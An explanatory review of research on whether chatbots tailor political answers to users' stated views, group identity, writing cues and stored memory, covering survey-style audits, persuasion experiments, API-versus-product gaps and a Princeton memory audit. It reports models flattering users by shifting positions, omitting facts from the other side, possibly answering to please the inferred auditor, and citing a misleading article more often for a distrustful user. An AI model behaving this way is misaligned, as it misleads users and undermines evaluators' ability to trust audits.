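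A third test kept the question the same but used a biography to describe the user as liberal or conservative. The gap between answers to the two kinds of user ranged from 0.83 to 1.48 points among the open-weight models, and was 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. Google's Gemma 3 had one of the largest gaps, at 1.47, whereas the newer Gemma gave blanket refusals on abortion. The model version could explain this contrast, but so could the test format, because a survey that requires one of five options leaves no room for a long reply about both sides. That format can reveal a tendency that refusals normally hide, or exaggerate one that users would seldom encounter.

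Researchers at the State University of Campinas in Brazil tested 21 models and found that all of them shifted their answers toward the user's stated politics. La Banca (2026) describes the study, *LLMs are ideological chameleons* (*Scientific Reports*, May 2026), in *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization*. The researchers compared answers for a left-wing user, a right-wing user and a user with no stated politics. When the user stated no politics, 20 models fell to the left of the midpoint, some only just, and Grok 4.1 fell to the right.

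The researchers ranked the models with a "chameleon index". Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B changed its answers least, and Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5 Nano changed theirs most. Size alone did not explain the ranking, so the link between size and sycophancy that Perez and colleagues found in 2022 may not hold across companies. Answers differed more on public safety and the economy than on corruption, justice and democratic institutions. According to La Banca, the answers contained no factual errors but left out facts and opinions that went against the user's side.

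### When the user argues back

Unlike Timoneda's scripted users, the five personas that Bisbee and colleagues built in early 2026 responded to what the assistant said. They argued with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone, and repeated each combination 100 times. Each persona tried to persuade the chatbot, and ended the conversation with one codeword if it seemed to have succeeded and another if it had given up.

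Bisbee and colleagues report that the chatbots moved towards the persona's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. But an accurate chatbot would sometimes agree with a persona, for instance with the centrist persona's belief that vaccines are broadly safe. The chatbots also recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts depending on the persona, which is stronger evidence of tailoring.

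The personas were also language models, so they could have produced the agreement by yielding to the chatbots. Bisbee and colleagues had another model check the conversations and found that the personas held their position more than 85% of the time in most conditions. The confrontational personas almost never softened their position, yet the chatbots agreed with them most.

The chatbots' factual claims varied much less than their general tone. Each conversation ended with several fixed questions. ChatGPT essentially always rejected the idea that vaccines do more harm than good, and its account of what causes global warming did not vary with the persona. The exception was its softer replies to extreme conservatives about illegal voting. Grok's answers varied slightly more. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that the chatbots adapt their answers when a question leaves room to hedge. An answer about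 election fraud can acknowledge "concerns" and remain accurate, but the vaccine question calls for a yes or a no.

A second Brazilian team, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), made a more direct comparison between asking models for their opinions and arguing with them in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*. Claude Opus 4.6 played users who talked to 13 models about 38 topics in Portuguese. In one condition, the user stated a position and demanded the model's opinion for five turns. In the other, the user argued one side with facts and examples and never asked for an opinion. The team labelled a model sycophantic on a topic if it ended up agreeing both with the user who supported a claim and with the user who opposed it.

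The median model met this definition on 50% of topics when users asked for its opinion and on 78.9% when they argued. Nogueira and colleagues describe the increase as two- to threefold, but their own medians give a factor of about 1.6. Individual models varied far more than that:

| Model | Sycophantic when asked | Sycophantic when argued with |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 87% |
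| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 76% |
| Grok 4.2 | 45% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 37% |
| Kimi K2 | 32% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 8% |

Haiku sometimes argued against whichever side the user took, which is a different kind of tailoring. Llama refused in 30% of the conversations that asked for its opinion, but when users argued, no model refused more than about 1% of the time. This fits what DeepSeek and Mistral did before Timoneda's test question, and rules about political opinions seem to apply mainly when someone asks for an opinion.

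Some models even conceded points to users who argued against vaccines, evolution or human-caused climate change. Timoneda's sceptics mostly failed to win such concessions, perhaps because they repeated suspicions, whereas Claude, playing the user, cited data and international comparisons. The arguer's skill mattered mainly when the model already held an opinion. Real users are rarely so well prepared, so these rates may be higher than in ordinary conversations.

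A chatbot that comes to agree with a user may be flattering them or responding to a good argument. A fair-minded person who heard five rounds of evidence for one side and none for the other might also change their mind. Nogueira and colleagues cannot tell these explanations apart, and they ran each combination of model, topic, user and condition only once, so chance contributed to some of the labels. Whichever explanation is right, when chatbots give in this way, two users on opposite sides each end up with a chatbot that has come to agree with them.

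### What developers promise and test

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, instructs them not to have an agenda and not to change their position merely to agree with the user. GPT-5.5's answers on abortion seem inconsistent with the second rule. Timoneda points out that neither the Model Spec nor Anthropic's statement on political even-handedness explains what an assistant should do once it has inferred a user's politics.

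The companies' tests mostly vary the question, not the person asking it. In October 2025 OpenAI described an evaluation with about 500 prompts, in which each topic appears in five versions, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative wording. The test catches some echoing, because one of the faults it scores is escalation, where the reply mirrors and magnifies the user's slant. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in real use showed signs of political bias. Most of those replies weren't about politics, so the second figure is weak evidence about political conversations. Each test is also a single prompt and reply, so the evaluation doesn't cover conversations in which a user reveals their politics over several messages or presses for an answer.

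Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, gives a model paired requests from opposite political sides, such as to argue for each party's health policy, and checks whether it helps both equally well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. This is a sensible test of fairness, but an assistant that gave every user an excellent case for what they already believed could score 100%. The test would also be unlikely to detect the imbalance in Claude Opus 4.8's responses on abortion, where it answered some users but not others who asked the identical question.

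On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it praised poor ideas too warmly. Three days later, the company began to reverse the update because the model was too agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it first had seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released it anyway.

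People noticed that failure because the flattery was obvious within a single conversation, whereas political echoing rarely is. Timoneda proposes that companies publish four numbers for each political topic: how often the assistant answers, how much that depends on the user's views, how far its position moves with those views, and what its refusals convey. Companies would need to repeat the test for every release. Outsiders can't reconstruct the figures later, because companies retire old models. The comparison between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 was possible only because Timoneda had saved the February conversations.

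## Do chatbots change their answers when they know only who is asking?

If a chatbot has only a label for the user, such as "conservative" or "retiree", and no stated opinion to echo, it can tailor its answer only by predicting what such people usually think and shifting the answer towards that. Fu and colleagues call this stereotyping, but they use the word descriptively, because a prediction about a group can be accurate.

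Guessing a user's views from their group can still be wrong about the individual. Suppose 80% of a group opposes a carbon tax. A model that leans against the tax for everyone in the group gives the other 20% answers that lean away from their own views. Echoing what each user says doesn't cause this mismatch. Group-based guessing could therefore make views more similar within groups and more different between them.

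### A group profile or a stated opinion

In August 2026, Fu and colleagues reported testing whether 13 models tailored their answers to users' identities and to their opinions. They used 450 dilemmas about the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy, each with a news item containing facts that supported both sides. In one, stricter air-quality standards had raised investment in new renewable-energy projects by 22% and manufacturers' compliance costs by 12%. In the identity test, the researchers also gave the model a profile of one of nine groups that the Pew Research Center had identified among Americans in 2021, from the "Progressive Left" to "Faith and Flag Conservatives". In the opinion test, they instead gave it a first-person argument for one side, worded to reveal nothing about the writer.

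When given only a user's profile, all 13 models shifted their answers towards the side of the user's group. Fu and colleagues measured the gap between each model's rightward and leftward shifts on a scale from −10 to +10. With profiles, the gap was 15.8 points for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, compared with 4.6 for Meta's Llama 3.3 and 4.0 for Mistral Small 3.2. With stated opinions, it was 10.3 for Llama, 8.3 for Mistral and −5.2 for Kimi, which moved away from the position the user argued for. Across the 13 models, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.76, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. A company that tested Kimi only with stated opinions would have missed how strongly it responds to profiles.

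A more extreme label didn't always produce a larger shift. Six models moved less far to the right for Faith and Flag Conservatives than for the milder Committed Conservatives. With the more extreme label, these models tended to become more detached. They commented on how the news item targeted the group, but they didn't take the group's side.

When models received a profile and an opinion together, their answers shifted by an average of 3.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the model. The two separate shifts add up to 6.6 to 10.5 points. The combined shift was smaller partly because the profile and the opinion sometimes moved answers in opposite directions, but it was also smaller than the sum when they moved answers in the same direction. The scale may explain part of that, since an answer that one cue has already moved close to +10 can't rise much further.

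In some of the conflicting cases, chatbots seemed to respond more to the usual views of the user's group than to what the user had just written. When a Committed Conservative argued for a left-wing position, Kimi moved 6.9 points to the right and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B moved 6.8. But another language model, GPT-4.1, wrote these arguments in each group's voice, and it sometimes failed to argue against the group's usual views. In one published example, a member of the "Outsider Left" was supposed to take the conservative side on family leave, but ended up asking to make paid leave "a right, not a favor". If other arguments failed in the same way, some of these users never disagreed with their group.

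The AI judges also recorded how one-sided each answer was:

| | No cue | Identity | Opinion | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats one side as the only defensible one | 18% | 30% | 38% | 49% |
| Leaves out one side's facts | 9% | 20% | 28% | 39% |

On average, a profile made answers more one-sided, but only about 60% as much as an opinion did. Fu and colleagues conclude that tailoring to identity is harder to notice, because an answer can move towards the user's group and still discuss both sides. The effect varied widely between models. On economic questions, adding a profile raised the share of answers that treated only one side as defensible from 16% to 63% for Gemma 4, but lowered it from 13% to 11% for Llama.

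### How far the test itself encouraged tailoring

The profile was in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer normally writes. These instructions described the model as analysing the news for a user with this background, which it could reasonably have taken as a request to write for such a person. The instruction to give an opinion in no more than 200 words discouraged the refusals that Timoneda met so often on abortion. The model was also told not to mention the user's social category, so it couldn't openly acknowledge that it was addressing, say, a religious conservative.

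The profiles also included opinions along with identity. The one for Faith and Flag Conservatives mentions support for Donald Trump, opposition to same-sex marriage and a strong preference for military strength over diplomacy. Military spending was one of the topics in the test, so on some dilemmas the model had little to infer. For those dilemmas, the experiment compares a group's stated opinion with an individual's.

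To check whether the position of each cue mattered, Fu and colleagues moved the profile into the user's message for Qwen3-32B and the opinion into the system prompt for Llama, using 30 dilemmas for each. Both models still shifted their answers, so neither effect depends entirely on the cue's position. But position could still explain the negative correlation. A model that follows its system prompt closely and gives less weight to the user's message would look sensitive to identity and resistant to opinion, because the profile was in the system prompt and the opinion was in the user's message. Ruling this out would require the same swap on all 13 models.

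There is also no human check on the identity-only results. The correlation of 0.63 between the AI judges and people came from 100 answers in which the user had supplied both a profile and an opinion. Every model moved towards the group's side, which is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but the effect could be much smaller in ordinary use.

In a further test, five of the models received a political persona of their own. The persona changed their starting positions but explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far a user's cues then moved their answers. A developer who told a chatbot to be more conservative would probably get more conservative answers that still shifted with the user's cues about as much as before.

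### The same survey for a Democrat and a Republican

A party label without a profile can also reverse a model's answers. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel collected 30,990 responses in April 2026 from GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. Most of the items came from Pew surveys whose respondents had given their party. To test the effect of identity, they added one sentence before each of the 500 items that divided Democrats and Republicans most: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", or the same for a progressive Democrat.

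Each item had ordered options, and the model had to choose one. Törnberg and Schimmel compared its choice with the survey answers, using a measure called the Wasserstein distance. For a single choice it comes down to:

distance = average steps between the model's option and people's options ÷ most steps possible

In an invented example, an item has four options, from "strongly favour" to "strongly oppose", and half of Democrats choose the first, 30% the second and 20% the third. A model that chooses the first option is on average 0.7 steps from Democrats' answers (0 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.2). Dividing by 3, the most steps possible, gives a distance of about 0.23. If the model's answer is further than that from Republicans' answers, the model counts as closer to Democrats on this item.

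| How the user introduced themselves | Items on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

When the user was a conservative Republican, all six models gave answers closer to Republicans' than to Democrats' on most items. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 moved furthest, staying closer to Democrats on only 14–15% of items. On the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, five of the six models moved from the left half of the scale to the right half.

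The models may have changed their answers partly because they read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as "Give me a conservative Republican's view", which is an instruction. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this almost certainly contributes. But they found the same pattern in a weaker form when the user claimed to be a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, or at the Center for American Progress, a progressive one. Those claims don't resemble instructions, so some of the change is probably a response to who is asking.

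### The model's guess about the auditor

Many audits have found that language models lean left, and these six models did too when the user gave no introduction. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that such audits partly measure how much models flatter the auditor. Few people other than researchers and pollsters send a chatbot hundreds of multiple-choice questions about politics, so the model may give the answers an academic would like. Survey researchers have long known that people, too, answer differently depending on who interviews them.

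To test this, they asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan items. With no introduction, 75% of the models' answers were the option that Democrats favour. This rose to 87% for the progressive Democrat and fell to 19% for the conservative Republican. When the models described the likely user in their own words, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, a pollster or someone similar, and 91% cited the survey format as the clue.

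The same data also contain evidence against the argument. The models gave this imagined researcher an average rating of 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), just below the midpoint of 4. Also, a model asked which answer someone wants may just give the one it rates as correct.

A better test is to tell the model that the user is not an academic. Törnberg and Schimmel tried three more introductions on the same 30 items. Introducing the user as a retiree filling in a survey moved the answers 0.032 away from Democrats, and introducing them as an "ordinary American" moved the answers 0.035. Introducing them as a student doing civics homework left the answers almost unchanged. The conservative Republican introduction, by comparison, moved them 0.47. The retiree introduction removed very little of the left lean, though it should have removed much of it if the models leaned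 left mainly to please a liberal professor. The retiree and "ordinary American" introductions did still mention a survey, so the models may still have inferred that a researcher was behind it. Models' guesses about the auditor may well affect audits, but these results suggest that they account for a small part of the left lean.

Törnberg and Schimmel also report that the models moved eight times as far for the conservative as for the progressive, which they take as a sign that the models already assumed a progressive user. The ratio is unstable because it divides a shift of 0.081 by one of only 0.010. When they averaged four runs instead of using one, the leftward shift for the progressive was 0.000, so no meaningful ratio could be calculated.

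A ceiling effect, where the starting point leaves little room to move, could produce the same imbalance. In the invented example, 0.23 is the smallest distance from Democrats that any answer can have, because Democrats disagree among themselves. Switching from the second option to the first would take the model further from Republicans but no closer to Democrats, so the measure would not detect a real move to the left.

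The share had less room to rise than to fall, and by a rough calculation the two labels moved it by about the same proportion of the room available. Using the middle of each range in the table, the progressive label raised the share from about 74% to 89%, nearly 60% of the way to 100%. The conservative label lowered it from about 74% to 29%, about 60% of the way to zero.

Törnberg and Schimmel recognise the ceiling. They argue that a model with fixed left-wing views should have resisted moving right, yet the models that leaned furthest left moved furthest (a correlation of 0.80). But if all six models end up in roughly the same place for a conservative, those that start further left must move further, whatever the reason for their starting point. The correlation is also imprecise because it rests on only six models. The imbalance therefore doesn't show whether the models assumed a progressive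 user. Whether or not they did, their answers to a Democrat and a Republican differed greatly.

### One-line labels in the 2024 election

Identity had subtler effects on open-ended answers. In the MIT election study, described in full in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), researchers put sentences such as "I am a Republican" or "I am Hispanic" before their questions. They compared the answers by turning each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The cosine distance between two embeddings is 0 when the lists point in the same direction, and it grows as they diverge.

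Answers to the same question with two different identity labels were about 0.08 apart on average. That number is hard to interpret because answers to the same question also varied from day to day. Labels even changed answers about how elections work, where the facts are the same for everyone. But the distances were larger for questions about the candidates and the significance of the election, which chance alone would not obviously explain. GPT-4o's answers changed most with party labels and least with "I am White". Cen and colleagues suggest that models may treat some groups as closer to the typical user than others. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, the most sensitive model overall, showed almost the opposite pattern.

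On August 11, 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked about healthcare as a political issue. For a Democrat, the answer began with Democrats' support for wider access and affordability, then gave the Republican position. For a Republican, it began with Republican priorities such as less government involvement, lower costs and more consumer choice. Both answers covered the Affordable Care Act and pre-existing conditions. They differed in order, emphasis and wording, but neither contained anything false.

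Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* that an embedding can't show whether a difference like this matters, because it registers changes in style as well as substance. They went back to the same election answers and paid 5,760 people to rate whether pairs of them shared a "deep meaning", which included facts, tone and framing but not sentence structure. Their paper is about a statistical method, however, and they report how precise the estimates from the 14,400 ratings were, but not how much the answers differed.

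### Whole profiles and the choice of facts

In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether models select different facts for different people. In November 2025 they asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, including gun control, abortion access and the trade deficit. They repeated every question for 100 invented Americans, whose profiles included details such as age, sex, education and occupation.

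The researchers again compared embeddings, this time by similarity, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. The average was 0.86, and individual models ranged from 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Grok 4. To separate tailoring from chance, the researchers also asked each model one question, about the health effects of genetically modified food, 100 times with the same profile. For 20 of the 25 models, answers to different people were less alike than these repeated answers to one person. When the researchers compared which organisations and other named entities the answers mentioned, this was true of only 14 of the 25 models, about what chance would produce. The control covers one topic and one person, so it can't show how much chance contributes elsewhere, but it suggests that profiles change the emphasis of an answer more than the names in it.

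The clearest examples involved age. When asked whether the US border with Mexico was secure, Qwen3-Max opened some answers with facts about enforcement and others with facts about geography. The people who got the enforcement answers were 39 on average and 51% were women, while those who got the geography answers were 21 on average and 64% were women. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a small group of users, all under 21, a simpler explanation that compared border documents to a library card. Banyas and colleagues think simpler answers for children may be desirable, but they worry about answers that stress enforcement for one sex and geography for the other. They noticed these patterns after looking at the results, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

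### Search tools in the United States and Japan

Nearly all of this work uses American parties and groups. An exception is a security study by Mochizuki and colleagues (2026), *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all with web search turned on, about 13 American and Japanese political parties. They used three user profiles that differed in ideology and political knowledge, and collected 3,861 answers in total.

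The researchers wanted to know how easily an attacker could plant false material in the answers, so they sorted the cited sources by how hard it would be for an outsider to publish in them. The user's profile had little effect on the mix of categories. This is only partly reassuring, because two newspapers with opposite politics could fall into the same category. Categories this broad could easily hide a small shift like the one Hagar found when a memory identified the user as a Democrat.

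The text of an answer may be less stable than its sources. Mochizuki and colleagues cite Japanese-language tests by Miyazaki and colleagues in which answers leaned towards the ruling party by default but shifted substantially when users stated their political stance. This resembles the American results. Because these users announced their politics, the tests provide little evidence about what a chatbot infers from a Japanese user's age or occupation.

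### Names, writing style and plain statements

Most people reveal their identity less directly. Kearney and colleagues (2025) studied how models respond to identity cues in the way people write their earlier messages, and found that answers varied with the user's race, gender and age. The questions covered health, law, government benefits, politics and pay. Doctors had checked that the right answer to each medical question was the same for everyone.

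Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, reused these questions to test whether the result depends on the type of cue the model gets about who the user is. They added three tasks: judging medical claims, deciding who was at fault in a personal dispute, and writing about political issues. Seven models, including GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, produced about 10.5 million answers. Eight tasks and three traits (age, gender, and race or ethnicity) gave 24 comparisons for each type of cue. For three of the six cue types, the table shows how many comparisons showed a statistically significant difference between groups.

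| How the model learned the trait | Differences found, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| A name in the system prompt | 1 |
| An earlier conversation written by a real person | 9 |
| A direct statement by the user, such as "I am female" | 20 |

These counts don't measure how large the differences were. With so many answers, a test can detect even a trivial difference, and treating repeated answers to the same question as separate evidence makes this even easier. Finding almost no differences for names is therefore more informative than finding 20 for direct statements. Still, some of those 20 were not trivial. When users stated their age, models told older people to seek medical attention over 10 percentage points more often, and suggested salaries up to $5,000 higher.

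Politics was among the least affected subjects. Across all six types of cue, responses differed in 3 of 18 comparisons for questions that called for a liberal or conservative answer, 3 of 18 for writing about political issues, and 11 of 18 for personal disputes. In one of the political differences, non-binary users received more liberal answers. The models tested were small or already old by 2026, and newer ones may infer more from the same hints.

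A direct statement of identity affects a model's answers differently from a subtle cue, not just more strongly. Real conversations produced group differences in nine comparisons, but another cue produced exactly the same differences in only two of them. Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may take an explicit statement as a request to personalise, but fail to connect a name or a writing style with the same identity. They used only five real conversations per group and didn't control the subject matter, so an apparent effect of age or race could come from what those five people happened to discuss.

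Dialect may be an exception to the weakness of indirect cues. Weeber and colleagues report that Tonneau and colleagues, who used the same questions in 2026, found the strongest effects for dialect and explicit statements, and weaker ones for names and past conversations. People who write in a dialect reveal it whether or not they mean to. The 2026 result covers health, law and pay as well as politics, so it doesn't establish how much dialect changes political answers.

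A political label is the only cue that clearly changes chatbots' political answers, and users rarely volunteer one before a neutral question. Cen and colleagues don't expect people to introduce themselves with "I am a Democrat". Someone who mentions their party will often give an opinion too, which leaves the chatbot less to infer. A user who has revealed only a name, age or occupation will probably get much the same political answer as anyone else, perhaps with a different emphasis. Chatbots are more likely to guess a user's views from their group when a political label reaches the model without the user repeating it, for example through custom instructions or a stored memory.

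## Do memory and past chats tilt answers in real accounts?

In the one audit that switched memory on and off inside people's own accounts, memory tilted ChatGPT's political answers towards the user's party by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The effects are much larger when experimenters write a political fact into a model's memory. The findings are compatible because ordinary memories seldom contain the user's politics, and ChatGPT doesn't draw on those memories for every answer.

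### How a remark in one chat reaches another

A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so any memory has to come from the software around it.

ChatGPT's memory starts by extracting details from a user's chats. When OpenAI launched the feature in April 2024, the model saved short notes during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025, the company added a background process that picks out details from past chats without any request from the user. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, named after that process, describes the version that the company began to release in June 2026. This version keeps a running summary of the user and updates it over time, so a note about a coming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one.

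The stored material is broader than the summary. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved notes, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Deleting a chat doesn't delete the notes saved from it.

When the user asks something new, ChatGPT looks for relevant details only if they seem likely to improve the answer. It adds the details it selects to the model's input, along with the question. Outsiders can't see exactly how ChatGPT does this. A list of sources may appear under the answer, but OpenAI warns that it may not show everything that shaped the response.

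Memory can also affect how ChatGPT words a web search before it answers. OpenAI gives the example of a restaurant search that takes account of the user's diet. If ChatGPT did the same for a question about a candidate, it could retrieve different pages for two users before it wrote either answer.

### What ends up in memory

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 saved memories from 80 ChatGPT users, who had donated copies of the data that European data protection law entitles them to obtain. ChatGPT had saved 96% of these memories without the user explicitly asking. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that the share was 95% among 7,051 memory updates.

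Politics was very rare in these memories. About 7% of them (151) contained information that European law treats as especially sensitive, such as health, religion or political opinion. Of those, 61% were about health and 2%, or about three memories, were about political opinion. The count is rough because a language model sorted the memories, and it agreed with human annotators only 73% of the time on average. But even ten times as many political memories would be under 2% of the total.

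Politics could be more common in American accounts today than in this sample. Nearly two-thirds of the donors were European, and the memories came from the older system of separate notes, which may pick up less than a process that summarises whole conversations. However, Dash and colleagues point out that OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unless the user asks.

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* suggests that it could be hard to get ChatGPT to store a political view. The researchers opened new accounts with GPT-4o and stated Democratic views in one and Republican views in another, on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. ChatGPT stored nothing, even when they repeated the statements up to ten times. They then argued for each view and answered ChatGPT's questions. On the Democratic account, ChatGPT saved a note about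 support for abortion rights after eight messages, then saved the views on DEI and guns at the first mention.

ChatGPT took longer to save the Republican account's views. It saved nothing after eleven messages in favour of gun rights, though it saved that view immediately once it had saved an anti-abortion one. It also saved nothing after twenty messages against DEI and ten about worries over vaccines, and replied with counterarguments. It saved these views only when directly told to remember them. If ChatGPT is slower to store opinions that it disputes, memory would tailor answers more for some users than for others. With only one account on each side, though, the difference could easily be chance.

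### Why tests through a programming interface can miss it

Most audits send text straight to a model through a programming interface (API). This is cheap and easy to repeat, but the model receives only what the researcher sends, with no memory or past chats. The API also leaves out other parts of the product, including its hidden instructions and filters, so audit results can differ from the answers a user gets in the product, even if that user has no saved memory.

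*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's chat window with the API versions that OpenAI provides for studying the chat models. It used 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half in the chat window and half through the API, in which another language model played a user drifting into conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience. GPT-4o flattered the user, escalated the drama or reinforced delusions nearly twice as much through the API as in the chat window, and it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the chat window. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, so researchers can't apply a standard correction to API results.

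Kirgis and colleagues used new accounts and temporary chats, so memory didn't cause these differences. They also found that one API version reversed its behaviour within two months, so part of any mismatch may come from testing at different times.

To avoid differences in timing, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, submitted each question to the API and the chatbot interface within seconds of each other. They tested seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems between March and May 2026, with memory off, on nine sets of questions about knowledge, reasoning, social bias and sycophancy. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. The researchers then tried to reproduce the chatbots through the API by adding copies of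 their hidden instructions that had circulated online and by changing the API's settings, but neither reliably closed the gap. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date, but other outside auditors would have the same problem.

Sources differ too. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found that, when asked for product recommendations, the ChatGPT and Gemini APIs didn't reproduce the sources shown in the chat products. Gemini's API showed 661 different websites, compared with 376 in its chat product.

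For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste 13 questions into their own accounts, where answers could reflect their histories. The researchers also asked GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash the same questions through the API. When asked to recommend five companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time through the API but only 35% in real accounts. On one medical question with four options, each option appeared among the answers from real accounts.

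Personalization probably explains some of this variety, but the comparison can't show how much, since real accounts differ from the API in other ways too. Wang, Ho and Koyejo also tried to imitate real users through the API. When they gave the model a written profile of an invented user, its recommendations tended to vary even more than those in real accounts. A short description may therefore influence a model more than a real user's history does.

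### The Princeton audit

To isolate the effect of memory, researchers have to change it and leave the rest of the product alone. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) did this from October 31 to November 3, 2026, in the last days before the US midterm elections. It recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants told the researchers their party, ideology and voting intention, but the researchers did not share these with ChatGPT.

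Each participant installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own account. Political scientists wrote the questions, which covered the Senate candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and voting advice. One question was how tariffs had affected the country. In another, the user said they cared most about the cost of living and asked whom to support for the Senate. The extension sent each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told whether memory had been on.

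CITP measured random variation by comparing two answers given with memory off, then subtracted it, as Hannak and colleagues did for search engines. The remaining difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points. Chance alone would produce one this large less than once in a thousand times.

This measure would also rise if memory pulled answers towards the centre or made them more erratic, so it doesn't establish CITP's claim that personalized answers contain more partisan slant. The second result is better evidence of tailoring. Memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party, or about 0.08 points on the judges' scale. This estimate is less secure, with a p-value reported only as below 0.05. If the scores followed a bell curve, an answer with memory on would be further towards the user's side than one with memory off about 53% of the time, compared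 with 50% if memory had no effect.

The judges found that ChatGPT recommended how to vote outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. CITP found no substantial differences in tone or sources, and it thinks the tilt comes from what the answers emphasise, which users would struggle to notice. CITP also cites Chang and Chen (2026), who found that personalization can affect a chatbot's responses even when the responses don't refer to it directly.

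These figures are preliminary. CITP published them on November 18 because they were timely, and it is preparing a fuller report with more experiments. The audit covered only one company's chatbot and only people willing to install an extension and share their answers. CITP also says that even with memory off, models can often still access the user's full name, approximate location and product usage data. If any of this information tilts answers, the audit understates the total tailoring.

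### What a single remembered sentence can do

Hagar tested memory under much tighter control in October 2026. He ran 3,000 trials with three OpenAI and three Anthropic models, on open-source software that shows everything the model receives. The five questions about the midterms included whether fraud was likely to play a role and which party would win the Senate. Each came with ten fixed search results: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one article that promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. The memory was one or two sentences in a hidden message just before the question.

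A memory that the user liked a publisher had the largest effect, raising the chance that the publisher appeared among the first three citations by 33 percentage points for left-leaning and centrist publishers and by 39 points for right-leaning ones. The Claude models cited about seven of the ten sources regardless, so the favourite mostly moved up the list. The GPT models cited about three, so the favourite often replaced a source the user would otherwise have seen.

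A memory that the user was a Republican moved the leading citations to the right by 0.125 on a scale from −1 to +1. That is like swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. The shift was statistically significant for only two of the six models. A memory that the user was a Democrat had a weaker effect, perhaps because the citations already leaned left without any memory.

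Hagar also tested memories of jobs that correlate with politics in the United States. College professors are among the most Democratic occupations and real estate brokers among the most Republican, but neither memory had a significant effect, and the estimated effect for the broker was slightly to the left. Jobs, names and other indirect cues also had weak effects in most tests without memory.

Another memory described a user who didn't trust the mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the integrity of the election. It moved citations to the right about as much as the Republican memory did. It also raised the share of answers that cited the misleading article by 6.3 percentage points on average, but that average describes none of the models:

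| Model | Cited the misleading article, no memory | With the distrust memory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24% | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26% | 20% |
| Three OpenAI models | 0% | 0% |

Only the change for Opus was statistically significant. Citing such an article doesn't mean endorsing it, and a model might cite it to correct it. Besides distrust, the memory included a theory that the article could seem relevant to. Still, the citation pointed the user to an article that other users were less likely to be shown.

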